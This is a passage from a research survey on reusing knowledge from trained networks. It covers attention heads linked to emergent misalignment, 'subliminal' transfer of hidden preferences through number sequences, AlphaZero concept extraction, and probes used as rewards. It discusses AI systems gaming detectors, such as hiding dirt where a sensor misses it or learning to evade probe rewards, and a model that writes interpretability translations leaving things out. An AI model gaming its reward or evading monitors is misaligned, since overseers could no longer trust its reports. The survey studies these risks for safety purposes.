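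Salman and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that a pretrained image network's biases can persist after the network is adapted to a new task, even when the data for that task have been cleaned of those biases.

### Heads from models that learned to give bad advice

A reward model reuses a whole network, but in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) moved only the contributions of a few attention heads. They worked with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on harmful advice in one field starts to give bad answers in unrelated ones. They made three such models from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

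To find the heads involved, they did the following for each model:

1. Average the model's activity over 50 misaligned answers, do the same for 50 aligned answers to the same questions, and subtract. The result is a direction associated with misalignment.
2. Copy the contribution of one head from the misaligned model into the original model, and measure how far the original's activity moves towards that direction.
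3. Repeat this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers, and keep the five with the largest effect.

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then let the misaligned models write freely, but replaced the five heads' contributions with those of the original model. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged misaligned but coherent. Each share is out of 144 answers to nine questions.

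| | Medical (%) | Finance (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model, unchanged | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The selected heads contribute to the bad answers, most of all in the finance and sports models. In the medical model, replacing random heads also reduced the share of bad answers, so only about 11 points of the 16-point drop are specific to the selected heads. Replacing the selected heads didn't make the answers less coherent, and it changed scores on a 30-question mathematics test by at most one question.

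The transplants between models used only the three shared heads, and the measure was how strongly a model favoured a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. In the finance model, this preference averaged 0.013. Replacing the three heads' contributions with the original model's lowered it to −0.107. Using the medical model's contributions instead gave −0.037, restoring 0.070 of the 0.120 lost. Averaged over questions, the medical heads restored 59% of the effect in the finance model, and the other five combinations restored between 83% and 119%. So these heads contribute something that is not specific to medicine or finance.

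This gives limited cause for alarm about reuse, because the recipient in each transplant was itself a misaligned model, and the transplant restored an effect that the researchers had just removed. They also did not compare these transplants with transplants of random heads or from a harmless donor. Copying the five heads into the *original* model is closer to what the inspector's makers would do. This moved the original model's activity along the misaligned direction 22% of the way to the medical model's position, 48% of the way to the finance model's and 52% of the way to the sports model's, compared with 3% to 5% for random heads. But this measures a change inside the model, and Haseeb and Tahir did not report whether the original model then gave worse advice.

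The experiment also copied the heads' outputs rather than their weights, so the donor model had to process the same text alongside the recipient. A head's output depends on what earlier layers send it, and training on bad advice may have changed those layers too. Moving only the heads' weights might therefore have a weaker effect.

### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

Distillation reuses neither weights nor activity, only what the source writes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that this can be enough to pass on a preference, even if the text has nothing to do with it. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment goes like this:

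1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

For some animals, the student names the teacher's favourite much more often than before. This is a carried preference, because the question has no correct answer. To test for slant, one would have to ask the student a question with a correct answer, such as how many households own a cat, and check whether it tends to overestimate the number.

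Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single step of training. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the step that gives the teacher its trait and the step that makes the student imitate the teacher point in similar directions, provided both models start from the same weights.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. A small training step gives the teacher its love of cats and changes its weights to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the step and ε its size. Take any prompt, such as a list of numbers, and let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about ε*J*Δ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

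δ = ηε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = ηε‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Since Δ is the direction in which the liking for cats grows fastest, any small step that overlaps with it makes the student like cats more. If the teacher's output on the prompt doesn't reflect the change, *J*Δ is zero and the student doesn't move.

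A student that starts from other weights has a different matrix, *J*ₛ. Even if we ignore all the other differences between the two models' outputs, the overlap becomes ηε(*J*ₛΔ) · (*J*Δ), which is no longer a square. Suppose a network has two weights and one output, and Δ is (0.6, 0.8). If *J* is (1, 2), then *J*Δ is 2.2, and the overlap for a student that starts from the teacher's weights is proportional to 2.2², or 4.84. If *J*ₛ is (1, −2), then *J*ₛΔ is −1 and the overlap is proportional to −2.2, so imitating the teacher would weaken this student's preference for cats.

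Real students take thousands of training steps, so *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) extends the account by adding up the pushes towards the trait over all of training. The trait grows if their sum is larger than the sum of everything else that moves the student along that direction. This is true almost by definition, so the useful part is measuring the pushes. When the teacher and student are different models, the account needs separate evidence that the student responds to the teacher's data in the right way.

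### Teachers and students from different models

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for transfer in one small step, but not that they are necessary. Many people thought they might be, because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this with small models whose training histories are public. Some models released as having different starting weights actually shared them, so the researchers had to train new ones.

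They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers from those teachers under many settings. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and by how much the median student in that group exceeded its own control. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

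| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14 | 2.5 |

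Transfer between different models is usually weak, but it is real, since chance would rarely produce even a third as many students that beat every control as there are in the last row. The medians include only students that beat every control, and more than 80% of the students in the last four rows did not. A few students gained much more, up to 61 points with different starting weights and data order. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

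Much of the preference can pass from teacher to student through how often each number appears. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn to match how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's replies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

In another set of experiments, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the teacher's probabilities include those for "bear". In a related version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names almost eliminated transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

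Passing on a preference and picking one up also turned out to be separate abilities. Teachers made from a partly trained copy of Pythia had little effect on students made from the same copy, but a larger effect on students made from copies saved later in training. If one host picks up nothing from a source, the inspector's makers shouldn't assume that the next host will be safe.

Ordinary prose can also carry preferences from one model family to another. Jürß and Liò studied texts by teacher models with a bias towards a subject such as Catholicism or New York, from which other researchers had removed every explicit mention of the subject. They averaged numerical summaries of these texts and subtracted the average for unbiased texts. When the unbiased texts came from the same teacher, the words closest to the result usually revealed the general subject. Across biased and unrelated subjects,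 the correlation between their verdicts and the truth was 0.83, but it dropped to 0.46 when they did not know the teacher. The method can detect the subject of a bias, but not whether the text is for or against it.

### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the student. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, telling the teacher that it loves cats is roughly equivalent to adding a fixed vector to its activity, and the student learns a similar vector. When the paper's researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. The account also predicts which preferences transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly never made the model choose the animal, and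 none of these preferences transferred.

Such a vector affects both what the model says about cats and which numbers it writes. The effect on numbers has no meaning and differs from model to model, which would explain reasonably well why another model usually can't learn from it. There is still weak transfer between different models, so their effects on numbers would have to overlap somewhat.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is based on meaning. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken such a link, but giving teacher and student the same noise made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This is good evidence that accidental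 connections carry much of the signal, and that sharing them helps the student decode it.

Hadley and Gultepe also found a vector like the teacher's in students when the teacher had a vector added to its activity, but not when it had only received an instruction. This seems to contradict the steering account, which the other researchers developed mostly with instructed teachers, but the two groups computed their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the vector a model produces when asked about cats, which may differ from the one it produces when instructed to love cats.

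Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks of the LoRA correction, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the text that tells a model who it is before a conversation starts. One student learned from a wolf-loving teacher under a system prompt that called the model Qwen. The student later mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, 19.9% when the prompt called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

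The title goes too far, because LoRA isn't always necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model even when the researchers retrained all the weights. Null results also seem to depend on the settings. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but instructed teachers in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments raised the same model's preference for the chosen animal to almost 100%. The dependence on the system prompt still matters for anyone who tests a host, because the host could seem free of the source's preferences in one context and show them in another.

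A test could also miss a preference if its questions are about the wrong thing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers changed. A teacher whose favourite was emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those it was from the same group, such as a similar colour. Someone who checks the inspector for a love of dirty kitchens should therefore also ask about other dirty rooms. All the teachers and students started from the same model, so the results don't show whether related preferences also pass between different models.

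### Variable results with images

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. They trained one teacher model to always choose pictures of a particular animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal half the time. They then showed both teachers pictures of one to eight coloured shapes and had them write numbers within a range that depended on how many shapes there were. The researchers kept only the pictures for which both teachers had counted correctly and kept to the range, and trained a separate student model on each teacher's numbers.

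In the best case, the student whose teacher preferred pandas chose the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. This difference of 9.9 points fell to 1.6 when the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely one. With a larger model and a preference for dolphins, the difference was larger with sampling (6.0 points) than without it (3.3 points). Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, produced differences of only 1.3 to 3.5 points in the main test, and most of these could be due to chance.

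In the panda case, the difference grew from 3.2 points with 512 pictures to 9.9 with 8,000. Hatami and colleagues explain this by extending the one-step argument, saying that if most examples push the student slightly towards the teacher, the pushes add up. But more pictures also meant more training steps, and in some other cases more pictures did not increase the difference.

The student's wording also became more like its teacher's. The researchers asked the models to explain their choices, removed animal names from the explanations, and compared them only when both students and the teacher had picked the same picture. On a scale from 0 to 100, wording overlap with the teacher was 14.5 for its own student and 8.8 for the control student. Training on a source's outputs can therefore pass on habits that nobody thought to measure.

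### Imitating a source and receiving its frozen parts

Subliminal learning requires the student to train on the source's outputs. If the inspector's makers freeze the robot's dirt detector and pass its single reading to the inspector, nothing moves the inspector's weights towards the robot's. The reading can still be biased, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the inspector to acquire a preference for dirt. That risk is higher if the makers use the detector's readings to train a new detector. It is highest if the new detector starts from the same pretrained network as the robot, which could easily happen if both companies build on the same open model.

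Stitching falls between these cases because the host receives the source's full activity. Another experiment by Nief and colleagues shows that activity can transfer a preference without any training of the recipient. The donor was a student model that had acquired a favourite animal. The recipient was the original model, without the LoRA correction and with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The researchers copied the outputs of the donor's feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, into the first half of the recipient's layers. The recipient then expressed the donor's preference. Copying worked at many positions in the text but not at the last token before the answer, so later attention heads probably have to move the signal.

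Apart from the reward models, this experiment and the transplanted heads are the most relevant to extraction, because in both a preference moved along with a part of the source. Both are also favourable cases for transfer. Donor and recipient came from the same original model, so the recipient's later layers could already use what they received, and the researchers chose the parts because they carried the preference. A company would instead choose a part for its skill, as with the mathematics modules described earlier. A fairly easy test of a part chosen for skill would be to take the donor that learned to give bad medical advice, copy the heads that matter most for recognising symptoms into the original model, and see whether that model's financial advice gets worse.

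## Knowledge taken out of networks and put to use

People can benefit from what a network has learned without plugging its parts into another system. They can study the network and act on the knowledge themselves, turn that knowledge into an ordinary program, or use a measurement taken from the network to train something else.

### Studying a network instead of running it

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a proposal called microscope AI. Developers would train a network to predict something, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and never let it act. Olah, who researches the inner workings of networks, confirmed that the account was accurate and credited the name to Nick Cammarata. Under this proposal, the kitchen inspectors would train a network on photographs of rooms, find out which signs of dirt it relies on, and write those signs into a handbook.

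In the discussion under the post, Steven Byrnes said the main safety gain is that the network doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. An agent chooses an output for its expected consequences, whereas a network being studied only produces activity for someone to examine. Olah also thinks that agents trained with rewards can go wrong in many more ways than networks trained to predict.

This gain concerns the network's behavior, and the knowledge taken from it can still be wrong. If a network rates every kitchen 2 points too dirty, a handbook that copies its ratings will have the same bias. But writing the rule down gives people a chance to notice the problem, because "Add 2 points for kitchen tiles" looks more suspicious than a matrix of weights. The microscope's protection therefore depends on whether people understand what they take out or merely copy it.

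Understanding a network could take a great deal of work. Olah imagined translating a whole network into code that people can read, which might be as long as the Linux kernel, with its millions of lines. Wei Dai asked how faithful such a translation could be. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. By that standard, a perfect translation would also preserve any slant in the network, and readers would still have to find it in the code.

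Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, was intrigued but not convinced. Go players had had access to programs stronger than AlphaGo for years, and had learned new corner openings by watching them play, but Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about go from the programs' internals. Researchers could not tell whether the programs used the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of go that mathematicians have worked out. Filan also pointed out that a simple concept may be hard to find, since neuroscientists can't recover people's everyday concepts from the wiring of a brain, even though those concepts are easy to understand.

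Experience since then supports the doubts about completeness. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to fully account for a model's mechanisms, but is finding it tractable to translate internal activity into text. The team already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A reader can use a translation to decide what to investigate, but can't run and test it by itself like an estimator. If a trained model writes the translation, that model can also leave things out.

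### Chess ideas for grandmasters

Chess has since provided the kind of example that Filan could not find in go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, although its objective did not reward playing like a human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not already have.

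AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and the method uses both:

1. Find positions in AlphaZero's games where a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagree about the best move.
2. For each position, take the continuation that the search preferred and several that it rejected.
3. Find a vector *v*, with as few large entries as possible, for which *v* · *z* is higher along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones. Here *z* is the network's representation of a position.
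4. Test whether the concept is teachable. Collect positions that fit *v*, train an early version of AlphaZero on the final version's moves in some of them, and test it on the rest.
5. Test whether the concept is new. Keep *v* only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than patterns from human games do.

The teaching step removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave 17 or 18 out of 1,000. The early version of AlphaZero learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, so the vectors represented something more specific than good chess play in general.

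Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues say this is only a proof of concept because there were so few players, and that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The test on the early version of AlphaZero controlled for this with random positions, but the test on the grandmasters did not.

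In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on another square, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The difference looks trivial, but with Black's pawn moved, White can later give up the queen and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster saw the point once AlphaZero's calculations were on the board, so this was more than copying. But the researchers found it hard to put the concepts into words, and the players never got a description of one. They learned from examples, much as a student network does in distillation. (The theorem about subliminal learning at least offers no reason to worry here, since grandmasters do not share AlphaZero's starting weights.)

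The ideas taken from AlphaZero may well reflect its training objective. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that AlphaZero's training had no penalty for winning slowly and that the program assumes an opponent who plays perfectly. Human players who are ahead often simplify the position to win quickly, and in drawn positions they set problems that a tired opponent may fail to solve. AlphaZero's ideas could therefore favour long, difficult wins that a human might spoil.

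The puzzles can't test whether a concept reflects better chess knowledge or just AlphaZero's different objective, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The novelty filter could make this problem worse, since it keeps whatever separates AlphaZero's games from human ones, whether the difference comes from knowledge or from the objective. One test would be to extract concepts from a second AlphaZero, trained with a small penalty for each move, and see which ones disappear. Another would be to have grandmasters of equal strength play on from the puzzle positions with a clock running.

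### Turning a small network into a program

Wei Dai had also asked whether anyone could translate a toy network of about 100 neurons into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state *h* as they go:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the current item and *y*ᵢ is the output. The method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. It then checks whether the hidden states form clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. Suppose a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5*k* + 0.2 for *k* = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the unit stores the whole number *k*. Once the states are discrete,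 *f* and *g* are lookup tables. MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts those formulas into a Python program.

A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters of hidden states, enough to encode two bits. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. The extracted program adds the way schoolchildren do, but in base two. It takes the two input digits and the carry, outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

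MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a current language model at the time, failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples. The researchers had already dropped tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in an otherwise good lookup table. Others came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities, as they did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

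The adder received the strictest check of any extraction in this report. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than those in training. The proof compares the program with addition rather than with the network, so it would have exposed an error copied from the network. This kind of proof requires an exact specification, and nobody can specify dirt nearly as exactly as addition.

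The networks were also easy sources of knowledge because their only objective was the right answer. If the same method worked on the cleaning robot, its reward might appear in the program as a line that adds 2 to the reading in kitchens, and an engineer could delete that line. This is unrealistic for now because the networks in the study were small, with at most 81 numbers in their hidden state.

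### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

MIPS also extracted programs for three of four small exercises based on Newton's laws. A larger network that predicts motion almost perfectly may still contain no program that is as easy to extract. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems.

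Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. This law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which kind of knowledge the network had, so they tested how it generalised from a small amount of new data.

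The test is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, with networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 labelled games.
3. Have it label other games, and repeat the whole procedure with new random labels.
4. Check whether games that reach the same board by different routes get the same label.
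5. Check whether games that reach different boards tend to get different labels.

A network that bases its predictions on the state of the board should treat identical boards alike and tell different boards apart. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second. The same transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve the first score and lowered the second. The other four designs improved on the first check after training but also got worse on the second.

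This seems to happen because different boards can allow the same moves. The networks gave more similar labels to boards with the same legal moves than to boards with different legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but with exactly the right legal moves. Value equivalence allows this kind of omission.

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The researchers compared the transformer with a reference model that received those quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones. They then retrained it to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, but its predictions were poor.

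Finally, they trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance to the sun. The reference model led to Newton's law every time, so the data were good enough to find it.

The errors varied from sample to sample with no consistent direction, so they look more like missing knowledge than bias. But the training objective may not be the only cause. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so at the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. After training, a linear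 probe on the vectors explained only 86% of the variation in position, which is too imprecise for calculating distances, let alone forces.

Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse. The table shows the share of the variation the best probe explained.

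| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

All these networks had the same objective, predicting the next position. Those given a long history did something like Kepler's curve fitting, while those given a short one represented the force that Newton would have used. The long-history networks also predicted better further ahead, so someone who wanted to extract the force would have chosen the wrong network by choosing the one with the best predictions.

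The near-perfect score for force is less impressive than it looks. Acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²,

and the force is proportional to it. If a layer contains the two positions the network saw and the one it is about to predict, a linear probe can do this sum itself, even if the network never computes a force. A control that measures selectivity would help to settle this. The planets in this experiment also all orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to infer its mass, as the transformer in the first study did. And a readable force doesn't show that the network would generalise from it when retrained, which was the original question.

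That makes the retraining test useful for choosing which network to take knowledge from. The Othello networks that scored better on the test were also better at learning to answer new questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces. The inspector's makers could retrain the robot's network on 100 photographs labelled by the amount of dirt, then check whether it gives an equally dirty kitchen and attic similar ratings.

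### A probe as another model's reward

An extracted estimate can also serve as a reward for training another model, but its errors then matter much more, because training rewards the model for finding and exploiting them. The dirt detector described at the start missed all the dirt on shelves, which was only 5% of the total. A new cleaning robot rewarded whenever the detector's reading falls could learn to move all the dirt onto the shelves, where the detector would miss it.

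Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, took this risk in order to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma 3, in the version with 12 billion parameters:

1. Gemma writes long answers to questions about subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, picks out the factual claims and checks them with a web search.
2. The researchers train probes on Gemma's representations to find the claims and predict which ones are false.
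3. When a probe flags a claim, a copy of Gemma, the student, decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a reply.
4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's verdicts about such replies, estimate whether the retraction or correction deals with the error. This estimate, multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, is the student's reward.
5. The student trains on this reward for 360 steps.

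During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the student's replies, and the reward probes run on that copy's representations. If the probes ran on the student's own representations, training could increase the reward by changing those representations without making the replies any truer. Because the copy is frozen, the student can affect the probes only through its text.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the student's own answers becoming more accurate and 13 from retracting or correcting false claims. The other 35 came from leaving these replies in the answer while the student was still writing it, which seems to have made it more careful about what it wrote next. A Gemma model not trained on the probes, but given the same monitoring and replies, made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so about half of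 the benefit came from using the probes as a monitor.

The probes extracted information that was hard to get by asking Gemma. When the researchers used them to choose the best of 256 replies, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma graded its own replies in words. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every reply.

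The probes' estimates seem to have remained reliable during training. The share of false claims that the student dealt with successfully, as judged by Gemini, rose over the 360 steps. It would be expected to fall if the student were only learning to fool the probes. The student made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6, so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. After training, the replies selected using the reward probes were equally good whether the probes ran on the student's representations or the original's. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach a student to evade the probes.

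These checks are weaker than they appear, because the final evaluation used the same prompts and tools as the labelling. If Gemini wrongly marks a true but obscure claim as false, the probe learns to flag similar claims, the student earns reward for retracting them, and the evaluation counts each retraction as a success. The researchers looked for such errors by hand, which helps, but a person checking a sample can easily miss a bias that affects only one subject.

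They also found the probes well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of claims rated 70% likely to be false were false. Good overall calibration can also hide bias in particular subjects. If a probe's ratings are 10 points too high for medical claims and 10 points too low for legal ones, the errors can cancel out, and a student trained on it would learn to retract true medical claims and keep false legal ones. Human fact-checkers who never see Gemini's labels could test for this by grading samples from each subject at several points in training. If the probes' scores in one subject keep rising after the fact-checkers' grades stop improving, the student has probably started to exploit the probes' mistakes.
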